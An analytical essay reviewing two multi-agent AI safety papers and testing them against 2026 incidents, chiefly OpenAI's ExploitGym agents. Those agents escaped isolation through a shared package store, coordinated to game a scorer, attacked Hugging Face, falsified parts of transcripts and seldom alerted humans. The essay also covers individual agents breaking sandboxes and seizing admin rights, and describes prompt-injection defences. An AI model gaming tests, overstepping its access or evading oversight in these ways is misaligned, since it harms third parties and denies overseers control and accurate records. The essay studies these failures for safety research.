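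The best-known case of a feedback loop among trading programs is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. In such a loop, falling prices lead the programs to sell, which pushes prices down further and triggers more selling. Suppose every fall of 1% triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of g%. If g is 0.5, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2%. If g is 0.9, it grows to 10%, and if g is 1 or more, the fall continues until something interrupts it. Faster programs don't necessarily raise g, but they leave people less time to step in.

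The flash crash is weaker evidence than it looks. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash, though they contributed by exploiting temporary market imbalances. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, but that doesn't show who started the fall.

The danger from many agents acting at once applies well to language models. If a few models make the decisions for thousands of apparently different agents, the agents may all read the same news and decide to sell, which would raise g. The danger from speed applies less well, because a language model takes much longer to answer than a high-frequency program takes to place an order. Even so, a company with thousands of agents couldn't review every decision. Language models can also consider why a price has fallen, and unless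 they all reason alike, some might decide to buy, which would dampen the loop.

The remedy may be harder to apply outside financial markets. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too far, as happened in 2010, and Hammond and colleagues suggest similar forced pauses for other groups of agents. But an exchange is a single place with a single price to monitor, and nobody has comparable control over agents that send emails, make purchases and write code across many companies. How often such agents would need stopping is also unclear. Most research on unstable dynamics uses small, abstract games and simple learning programs, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no frontier AI systems that had behaved chaotically.

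### Information asymmetries

Better models won't necessarily solve problems caused by private information, because being more capable doesn't make an agent more willing to share what it knows. Hammond and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and the other half $4,000, but only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will pay at most the average, $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 will keep it, although a sale at $9,000 would have made both sides better off. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, they offer no more than $4,000.

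Proof of quality would solve this. If owners of good cars can show a reliable inspection report, buyers will assume that anyone who doesn't show one has a bad car. The same reasoning works with many levels of quality, since the owner of the best unproven car always gains by proving its quality. Hammond and colleagues think AI agents could find disclosure easier than people do, because others might inspect their code or check their claims cryptographically. If a fact would also be useful to a rival, an agent could reveal it only on certain conditions, as DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed.

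There is some evidence that trading agents learn to profit from misleading others. The report cites an experiment by Shearer and colleagues (2023), in which an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. It also cites an experiment by Wang and Wellman (2020), in which a known form of market deception could be adapted to get past detectors but then worked less well, so detection can help even when it doesn't catch everything.

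### Commitment and trust

Someone can create an AI agent remotely, use it to cheat, and delete it the next day. Other agents therefore have little reason to believe its promises, and may turn down deals that would benefit everyone. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build up a reputation. Identifiers seem necessary for reputation to work, but they won't be sufficient. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, players could see their partners' records, yet cooperation improved far less than it did with enforceable contracts.

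Stronger commitments can be dangerous because the features that make a threat believable also make a mistake harder to correct. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It was meant to deter a first strike, since an enemy that expects certain retaliation has no reason to attack. An override that lets an officer cancel a launch after a false alarm would weaken that deterrent, because it gives the enemy some hope that the officer will also cancel a launch after a real attack. But even if false alarms had only a 0.1% chance of triggering such a system in any year, the chance over 40 years would be about 4%.

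Keeping a person in charge doesn't always help. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but trusted it to be right. Hammond and colleagues discuss this case alongside Dead Hand, although the problem here was misplaced trust in a machine rather than a binding commitment. A better safeguard for commitments is to let agents renegotiate when circumstances change, though an agent that renegotiates too readily will struggle to make credible promises.

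### Emergent agency

A collective capability is something a group can do that none of its members can do alone, such as a termite colony building a mound. In Hammond and colleagues' main example, separate tools for planning research, predicting how molecules behave and synthesising chemicals might together be able to design dangerous compounds.

A collective goal is harder to identify. The report follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, each moderation program on a social network might only filter unwanted posts or try to keep users engaged. If together they kept pushing users towards certain political views as conditions changed, it could be useful to say that the group had a political goal, although none of the programs did.

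Emergent agency is the only one of the ten failure modes and risk factors without a case study. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of collective agency that posed an obvious risk. They cite simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control. When the report appeared in February 2025, before the incidents of 2026, this factor therefore rested on analogy.

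The report also draws an inconsistent boundary between emergence and "mere accumulations" of abilities. It first treats an attack that splits a harmful task between two models as accumulation, but later calls this kind of attack the simplest example of a group having capabilities that its members lack. The chemistry example could also count as accumulation, since each tool contributes a skill it already has. Without a clearer test, researchers could disagree about whether a case shows emergence even if they agree on what happened.

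### What would count against the taxonomy

A taxonomy isn't true or false in the way a prediction is, and this one is especially hard to refute because Hammond and colleagues allow for both overlaps and omissions. An incident that fits three factors, or none, wouldn't contradict the report. The overlaps are considerable. For example, the report lists many agents' reliance on the same few models under network effects, as a source of correlated failure, and again under destabilising dynamics, as a reason why agents might all sell at once.

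Researchers can test the claim that each factor makes failure more likely by changing one factor, keeping everything else the same, and counting the failures. Tewolde and colleagues ran something close to this test for commitment. They added enforceable contracts to games in which models nearly always defected, and cooperation rose sharply. The token market in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment provides similar support for the claim about selection pressures.

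Evidence is mixed on whether more information helps agents cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation among Claude agents increased less when donors were told only about their partner's last gift, and not also about the gifts of earlier partners. But Tewolde and colleagues found that showing players the records of their partner's earlier partners reduced cooperation. If further experiments showed that removing information asymmetries usually had no effect or made outcomes worse, that would be a reason not to include them as a general risk factor.

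The taxonomy would also be weaker if most failures had causes outside it. GovSim is a possible example, because Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the collapses to models that couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions, and none of the seven factors covers poor planning. Hammond and colleagues could fairly reply that poor planning is outside their scope because a single agent can plan badly too, but a company that wants its agents to manage a shared resource would still need to fix their planning first.

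The lack of a ranking is a bigger practical problem than the overlaps. Hammond and colleagues give emergent agency, which has no case study, about as much space as factors backed by experiments. A developer who can work on only two or three of the seven gets little help in choosing. Experiments that change one factor at a time could provide a rough ranking by showing how much each change reduces failures. The ranking would probably differ between settings, since private information matters more in bargaining than in a warehouse where one company owns all the robots.

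## Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security

Hammond and colleagues list security as one of seven risk factors and discuss it only briefly. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues treat it as a field of its own. They define multi-agent security as protecting networks of AI agents against threats that arise or grow through the agents' interactions with one another, with people and with institutions. Their central claim is that security is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

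The name "multi-agent security" was in use before the paper appeared, as the title of a 2023 NeurIPS workshop whose six organisers included Schroeder de Witt and Krawiecka. Schroeder de Witt posted the first version of the paper alone in May 2025, marked it as work in progress and asked for contributors. By April 2026 the paper had 24 authors and the label "v1.0", and it still invited readers to contribute to later versions.

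The first version lists eleven kinds of threat and closes with a speculative vision of security among decentralised superintelligent systems. The 2026 version lists ten kinds and moves that vision to an epilogue. It adds attacks on robots and other physical systems, and it treats stealth and emergent behaviour as difficulties that affect all the other kinds of threat. It also has new sections on the origin of data, agents that rewrite their own memory, and governance.

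The paper adds less new evidence than its longer list of authors might suggest. At least five of its case studies, including the flash crash and the rewritten news articles, come from Hammond and colleagues' report, and the Cooperative AI Foundation supported both papers. Where the two agree, they often rely on the same events and experiments.

### How two safe agents leak a secret

Suppose a company has two agents. The records agent may read staff files and write to a shared folder, but must not publish. The website agent may read the shared folder and publish, but must not open staff files. When the records agent writes next month's rota, it notes that Ana is away for surgery. The website agent then publishes the rota, which makes Ana's medical information public even though both agents obeyed their rules.

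*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this with three capabilities. In the example, these are reading private files, publishing, and leaking, which requires the other two. The records agent can only read and the website agent can only publish, so neither can leak alone, but together they can. The proof also explains why some diagrams of a system don't show the danger. If every arrow leads from a single capability to another, any path to a forbidden capability starts from something one agent can do, so that agent could reach it alone. A diagram can show the danger only if it can represent a step that needs two capabilities at once.

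According to *Safety is Non-Compositional*, better component design can't fix this. That is true only while the agents keep the same capabilities and connection. The company could remove the website agent's access to the shared folder and have a person upload the rota.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that testing agents individually may reveal little about whether they are safe together. It constructs two families of agents, α and β, whose members are all safe alone on every input, but αᵢ and βⱼ are unsafe together exactly when i = j. With 100 agents in each family, 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs are unsafe, and testing the agents one at a time does not reveal which. Checking a whole system is possible in principle if each agent's context, the text it works with, can take at most N values. A system of n agents then has at most Nⁿ joint states, so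 following it for that many steps reveals everything it does. But even with N = 1,000, ten agents have 10³⁰ joint states, and real contexts can take vastly more than 1,000 values.

These proofs show that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. For evidence from real models, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who divided malicious programming tasks between two language models. Claude 3 Opus was skilled but refused harmful requests, while a jailbroken Llama 2 70B complied but was less skilled. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either model alone. However, the weaker model was "safe" only because it lacked skill. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one model's refusals can fail to prevent harm when another developer's model complies, but weaker evidence about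 two well-behaved agents like those in the rota example.

### Attackers and attacks

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues plan for worst-case attacks, guided by what is mathematically or physically possible. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) calls this approach anticipatory security. The attacker may be an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, someone who takes over an agent and gains its access to passwords and documents, or the owner of another agent in the network. Agents can also develop harmful behaviour without an attacker, just by interacting.

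In a swarm attack, many agents may flood a website with requests, or each may collect a harmless piece of information that becomes sensitive when combined with the rest. Other threats exploit trust between agents. For example, a robot with a tampered camera can corrupt the map that its whole fleet uses. Lu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to influence how its partner learned in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent first rewarded the partner for cooperating, then alternated between extortion and defection, and scored higher than it would have through mutual cooperation. The list also includes ways for agents to evade or undermine oversight.

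The 2026 version adds eight dimensions along which attacks differ, because these differences determine which defences can work. The table shows how the dimensions apply to the leaked rota.

| Dimension | Question | The leaked rota |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Does the attack leave signs that someone could notice? | Yes, but mainly when someone compares both agents' logs |
| Locality | Does it involve one agent or several? | It needs both agents |
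| Cascading | Does it spread to agents that had no contact with the source? | No |
| Multi-step composition | Does the harm come from steps that each look acceptable? | Yes |
| Time horizon | Does it happen at once or over a long period? | Either, since the note can sit in the folder for months |
| Attributability | Can investigators trace the harm to a cause? | They can trace the steps, but may disagree about the blame |
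| Directness | Did someone intend the harm? | No |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo it? | No, because readers may have copied the page |

The last row matters most for this company, which can't recall information that strangers have copied. A check before publication is therefore worth more than a good investigation afterwards.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that an attack that is bad on several dimensions at once is a qualitatively harder problem than one that is bad on only one. This is plausible for some combinations, such as harm that is both hard to notice and impossible to undo. But the dimensions overlap. In the rota example, locality and multi-step composition both largely reflect the fact that the leak took two agents, so counting them separately would exaggerate the difficulty.

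### Six groups of open problems

**Environment design** means arranging the agents' surroundings so that security doesn't depend on their good behaviour. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model reads the untrusted email but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before every action. If hidden instructions in the email say to send a contract to a different address, the software blocks it. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on the tasks. It has trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", because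 the first model can't write the plan without reading the email. The open question is how to extend this protection to many agents that each receive text written by others.

**Provenance** is the record of where data came from, and it becomes hard to follow when agents keep summarising and merging one another's work. If one of ten documents may be false, it is unclear how far an agent should trust a summary of them. A digital signature can prove who wrote the summary, but not that it is true. One proposal is to sign and annotate every change to the data so that later agents can give doubtful material less weight. Security teams already build provenance graphs from the logs of ordinary computers, but these can take up an impractical amount of storage. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues know of no proposal for detecting attacks in the provenance graphs of multi-agent systems. Long-term memory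 makes the problem more serious because a false instruction stored there can distort an agent's decisions for months.

**Protocols** are the shared formats through which agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, links agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol of April 2025 links agents to one another. Neither was designed mainly for security. In a "rug pull", for example, an attacker changes what a trustworthy tool does after an agent has connected to it. Cryptographic commitments might help the agent check that it is still using the tool it approved. One side publishes a fingerprint of some data or a plan, and others can later check that what it reveals matches. This could expose a changed tool description, but not a server that changes its behavior while keeping the same description.

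**Monitoring** has to catch harmful sequences of actions that are each acceptable on their own. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) built three "firewalls" for a travel-planning assistant from records of harmless and hostile conversations. The firewalls converted free-form requests into a fixed format, withheld personal data that the task didn't require, and checked each proposed action against learned rules. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and successful attempts to delete calendar entries fell from 45% to 0%. But a travel assistant's job is fairly predictable, and researchers still need to test whether such firewalls work in open-ended tasks and against attackers who study them.

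**Containment** keeps a compromised agent from affecting the others. Dividing the network into isolated parts would help, but it would also stop agents from working together. Peigné and colleagues (2025) tested a milder defense on seven agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory, where a malicious message could spread between agents and cause an explosion. They "vaccinated" the agents with a false memory of having safely refused such a message. Explosions fell from 23.3% of runs to 16.7%, and to 10.0% when the memory also showed the agent warning its colleagues. With or without the vaccine, the agents accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests. These results are encouraging, but a real laboratory would need a far lower explosion rate, so it would also need hard limits on what the agents can mix.

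**Attribution** means finding out which agents caused a failure. One candidate method is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference each participant makes by joining, across all possible joining orders. In the rota example, the leak occurs only when the second agent joins. Each agent is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the blame. If investigators also count the shared folder as a participant, the leak occurs only once all three are present, and each gets a third. The result therefore depends on what investigators count as a participant, and it doesn't account for who should have foreseen the problem. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that malicious agents may disguise their contributions, so any such calculation needs records that agents can't falsify.

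### Agents with borrowed identities

Useful records have to show which agent did what. Access control, the usual way of deciding who may open or change something, assumes that users have stable identities. An employee may keep the same account for years, but an agent may exist for two minutes, start three more agents and disappear. Agents also often work under their users' own logins.

Suppose Maria's AI assistant asks a travel-booking agent to book a trip, and that agent asks a payment agent to pay for it, all under Maria's password. The log records all three agents' actions as Maria's. Each agent can do everything she can, including reading messages unrelated to the trip. If one misbehaves, changing the password to stop it also stops the other two.

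It would be safer to give each agent its own credential that names its principal, lists what it may do and expires when the task ends. The payment agent's credential might let it spend up to $500 before five o'clock and do nothing else. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider traceable identifiers necessary for attribution. They note that a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still under consultation in spring 2026.

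Separate credentials would not have protected Ana, because both of the company's agents were who they claimed to be and had permission for what they did. To protect her, a permission system would have had to judge a read and a later publication together, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call an open research problem.

### What security costs

An old rule from military computing would have prevented the leak. Once a program has read a secret file, it may write only to places that are at least as secret. Under this rule, the records agent couldn't write to the shared folder after opening a staff file, even to note the date of a meeting. To let harmless notes through, the system would have to judge whether each note reveals private information, which requires understanding what the note means. A language model could do that, but it would sometimes be wrong, and an attacker could try to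 manipulate it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this a trade-off between security and utility. They add that security requirements can conflict with each other. Encrypting the messages between agents protects them from eavesdroppers but also hides them from a monitor, and detailed logs help investigators but give attackers more data to steal.

How much usefulness a company must give up to secure its agents is an empirical question, and two of the paper's examples suggest that the loss can be small. The vaccinated agents were as cooperative as before, and the firewalls reportedly did not stop the travel assistant from completing complex tasks. Both defences protected agents with well-defined jobs, where it is easier to tell legitimate requests from suspicious ones.

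### Governance at three levels

The 2026 version argues that technical defences won't be enough, partly because regulators assess one model or company at a time. It looks at governance at the level of institutions, protocols and runtime enforcement.

Institutions have made the least progress on risks that arise when agents interact. The European Union's AI Act does not mention them. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI covers cascading errors and unintended coordination but is voluntary. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want protocols to provide for enforceable limits on what agents may do and records good enough for an audit, but MCP and A2A specify neither.

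The best evidence concerns enforcement. Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated market, where they drifted into collusion. Written prohibitions in the agents' prompts had no measurable effect. Collusion fell when separate software enforced a "governance graph", a public list of permitted states, allowed moves between them and penalties for violations. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that prohibitions alone don't constrain agents that are under pressure to optimise. One kind of market is narrow support for such a general conclusion, but it does suggest that relying on prompts is unwise.

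Safeguards also need wide adoption, because an attacker can enter through the least secure operator. Suppose 50 operators share a network, and each independently has a 2% chance of letting an attacker in. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the 40 largest operators became perfectly secure, the other ten would still leave a chance of about 18%. Regulating only the largest operators would therefore greatly reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Voluntary adoption is likely to fall short, since an operator pays the full cost of its own security while much of the benefit goes to others.

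Liability is also hard to assign, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, because every agent involved in an attack may have worked within its specification. This seems overstated when a single company owns all the agents. Whoever connected Ana's records to a public website through a shared folder may well have been negligent, even if both agents did exactly what their developers promised. Liability is harder to assign when the agents have different owners, none of whom could see the whole system.

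### Practitioners' lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation best known for its rankings of software weaknesses, publishes a threat-modelling guide for multi-agent systems. The guide uses MAESTRO, a framework that divides a system into layers, from the underlying model up to the community of agents. Engineers look for threats within and between these layers.

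An engineer can work through such a guide for a particular product. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' paper is harder to use that way because it ranges from home heating to public opinion and describes many problems that nobody knows how to solve. Its advantage is that it starts from how agents interact. A checklist organised by layer suits faults with a definite location, such as a poisoned tool, but engineers could check every layer of the rota system and find nothing broken. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* tries to combine the two approaches by using research on multi-agent security to adapt the guide to more autonomous and adaptive systems.

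In June 2025, a month after Schroeder de Witt's first draft, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) published *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, which maps open opportunities in the same area and proposes actions. They came from the security company Palo Alto Networks, the research institute RAND and the funder Schmidt Sciences. The two papers are not independent, as Nichols and colleagues thank Schroeder de Witt for his contributions and Schmidt Sciences supported the 2026 version of his paper.

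### Is this ordinary distributed-systems security?

Engineers have long known that a system can fail even when each of its parts works. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces this idea to 1995 research on mismatched software components and later work on features that work alone but conflict when combined. Engineers already test combinations of settings for this reason. Ordinary networks also face floods of requests, replayed messages and tools with deceptive names. A sceptic could reasonably tell a company to start with separate accounts, minimal permissions and good logs, and leave multi-agent security for later.

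Schroeder de Witt and colleagues accept that the threats they describe partly overlap with known ones, but argue that established defences rely on components with precise interfaces. A conventional payment program accepts only an amount and an account number, whereas a language-model agent accepts any text, so a sentence that one agent passes on as information may be treated by another as an instruction. The paper discusses secure hardware, encrypted computation and "zero trust" systems, which authenticate every request, but says repeatedly that it is unclear how to apply them to agents that communicate freely.

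This answer is convincing where security depends on meaning, as in deciding whether a rota reveals an illness, but much less so for borrowed passwords and false identities, where the main need is to adapt existing tools. Agents also don't always have to communicate freely. Abdelnabi and colleagues' firewalls worked partly by forcing requests into a fixed format, and a bank or hospital could accept the same restriction for its riskiest tasks.

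For open-ended work, researchers will have to test whole groups of agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that most security benchmarks still test single systems, and that scores on these benchmarks can't show whether a group succeeded through coordination or because one model was very capable. The newer TAMAS benchmark covers six kinds of attack on interacting agents, including impersonation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider the coverage far from complete and ask for longer tests in which attackers and defenders both adapt.

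## The multi-agent papers tested against the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit known software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hammond and colleagues had published their report more than a year earlier, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had last revised their paper in April, so neither group could have fitted its categories to the event.

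The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The researchers had only six days at the company, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack.

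### How the attack developed

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a program. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

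On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal store of software packages that all the agents used. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that OpenAI was also using a scorer to check how they got the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

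The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers and shared it. Over 90% of the 533 agents already on the message board joined in, and they reached production systems and private code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Early coverage, including a Fortune article (2026), said the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced these figures and nobody checked them in detail, but they suggest that most agents wanted both to find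 answers and to understand the scorer, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to.

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It then stopped the ExploitGym runs and cut the agents' network access. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

### Cooperation that nobody wanted

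The incident counts as collusion in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense of unwanted cooperation, though it was less secretive than the word suggests. The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer they imagined, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The agents also wrote their messages openly, in abbreviated English, yet they continued for days.

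The incident also gives some support to their concern about safety proposals in which one AI system checks another. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered it. A few held back. One refused to join on the grounds that the attack was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which it regarded as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reviewing, which is evidence of bias in an AI overseer but not of deliberate collusion.

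The category doesn't explain why some agents sacrificed their own chances for the group. Several risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information that only others could use. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and giving up that chance would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others gain 3 expected passes in total, and the agent loses 0.05. A selfish agent would refuse, but one that values another agent's pass even 2% as much as its own would accept. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they expected to lose even less.

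This would have been hard to predict from laboratory games. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single-round games, but they had been told to maximise their own points. The ExploitGym agents were not told to compete with one another, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding.

OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and that the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In some training runs, agents that improvised their own channels earned rewards for the result. During one run that contributed to the internal model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. This closely matches the risk factor that Hammond and colleagues call selection pressures. It also makes it look harder to promote cooperative skill without its harmful uses, as Dafoe and colleagues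 hoped to do. But OpenAI based this explanation on a review of old training records, and a proper test would compare models trained with and without the tool.

### What the group could do that its members could not

Hammond and colleagues lacked a case study of emergent agency, and the incident provides one, at least for a group's abilities. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scorer treats that answer. Agents could use the message board to arrange for others to get this information after they had stopped, and one such attempt revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. No single agent could have done this, however skilled or long-lived, so the group's ability was more than its members' separate abilities added together.

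The group's achievements were still limited. Wijk and colleagues never saw it find a general way to fool the scorer, and they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

There is less reason to attribute a goal to the group. Most of the agents individually aimed to trick the scorer, which is enough to predict what they did together. The group also looked little like the termite colonies to which Hammond and colleagues compared such systems, because it had managers. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it.

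The agents developed rules for claiming jobs, pausing work and vetoing plans, and these rules sometimes worked well. When the agent responsible for a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. Miscoordination and collusion can therefore occur in the same group at the same time, and here miscoordination may have limited the damage.

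### The shared package store

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' paper fits the incident best on how the agents made contact, because it counts changes to a shared environment as interaction. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox but connected the sandboxes to one package store, and the agents made contact through it.

Their concerns about identity and records also proved justified. Before July, many of OpenAI's research runs used the same login to the store. On the message board, anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The changes they found were obvious tests, but an investigator trying to assign blame would need records that agents can't alter.

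The paper's central claim, that safe agents can form an unsafe system, gets much less support, because these agents were not safe individually. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Many individual steps were plainly unacceptable, so a monitor would not have had to infer the harm from a combination of innocent ones. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company is judging in hindsight, but its claim is believable because the agents discussed their plans so openly.

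### Agents that broke the rules alone

OpenAI found several cases in its training runs of an agent doing something similar without help. In May, an agent that needed online files for a spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet by breaking through the package store. Another had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, so it broke into the place that held the original and copied it. A third gave itself administrator rights to change the time on a social media post. All three are examples of reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 and which also explains why the ExploitGym agents started to cheat.

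The number of agents matters even if they never communicate. If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%, but on average only two will. If the first to succeed can tell the others, hundreds may follow. This happened at Hugging Face, where the share of agents on the board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent's discovery.

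Contact also changed how agents justified their actions. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Contact also let an agent that was running out of budget hand its notes to a successor, so its work could continue. These effects are good reasons to treat the incident as a multi-agent failure, although its cause was not multi-agent. It is uncertain how much the attack depended on them, because Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model and couldn't rerun the test with communication blocked.

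Other incidents are harder to classify. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests may not be a clean single-agent comparison, since Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's incident report when they mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

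### Moltbook

The agents in the ExploitGym runs all worked for one company, and most were copies of the same model. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is closer to the open networks that worry Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. Its agents have many owners, and some also work as personal assistants or write code. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, and enforced those norms on others.

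If this is right, a platform could shape agents' behaviour through its voting system without their owners knowing. But an observational study can't easily separate social influence from other causes. Agents that run on the same few models may write alike whether or not they read one another. People may also have steered some of the agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the activity is social or only a performance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

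The platform's size is also misleading. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), Moltbook's home page listed more than 2.8 million agents but only about 1.5 million posts, so a large share of the agents cannot have started a discussion. Attention was even more concentrated, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of the upvotes, according to a finding cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). For now, Moltbook is better evidence that large networks of agents with different owners exist than of how such networks fail.

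### Whether any incident would have fitted

The Hugging Face attack fits at least five of Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors, but this is weak evidence for their framework. If each factor applied independently to 70% of multi-agent incidents, about 65% of those incidents would fit five or more. The framework would also have covered the opposite outcome. If the agents had sabotaged one another to protect their own scores, the incident would have counted as conflict.

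Some of the papers' claims were more specific. Hammond and colleagues did fairly well to include emergent agency when they had no example to copy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warned about shared environments and borrowed identities shortly before OpenAI's agents left their first note in the package store on 12 May, though an ordinary security engineer might also have objected to the shared login. The papers did much less to prepare readers for agents that sacrifice themselves for strangers, or for the possibility that training models to collaborate would cause the trouble.

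A stricter test is whether their advice would have helped. The table compares it with what OpenAI says it has done or is doing.

| Recommendation | Why it applied | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents in groups | Agents had been leaving one another messages in training since May | Expanding training and evaluations for interactions between agents |
| Give agents traceable identities | Many runs shared one login | Removed the shared login from new runs in early July |
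| Contain compromised agents | The package store connected the sandboxes | Removed the store from this research environment and tightened network isolation |
| Monitor for harmful coordination | Staff saw the messages but didn't grasp their importance | Expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning; is writing rules for when to escalate unauthorised coordination |
| Be able to pause a whole group | The runs continued after an alert in June | Developing tools to stop runs by type of agent or task |

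Containment would probably have helped most. Removing the shared login did not stop the July message board, because agents could still leave messages with only the permissions they needed to install software. Traceable identities would have made the investigation easier, but they wouldn't have stopped agents from leaving messages.

OpenAI would have learned little from group testing that wasn't already in its records. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the store failed on 4 July, OpenAI wiped it, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents built a new board. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026),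 researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. A company also needs a rule that requires someone to act on a warning. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

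## How deep the subfield papers go compared with field-wide surveys

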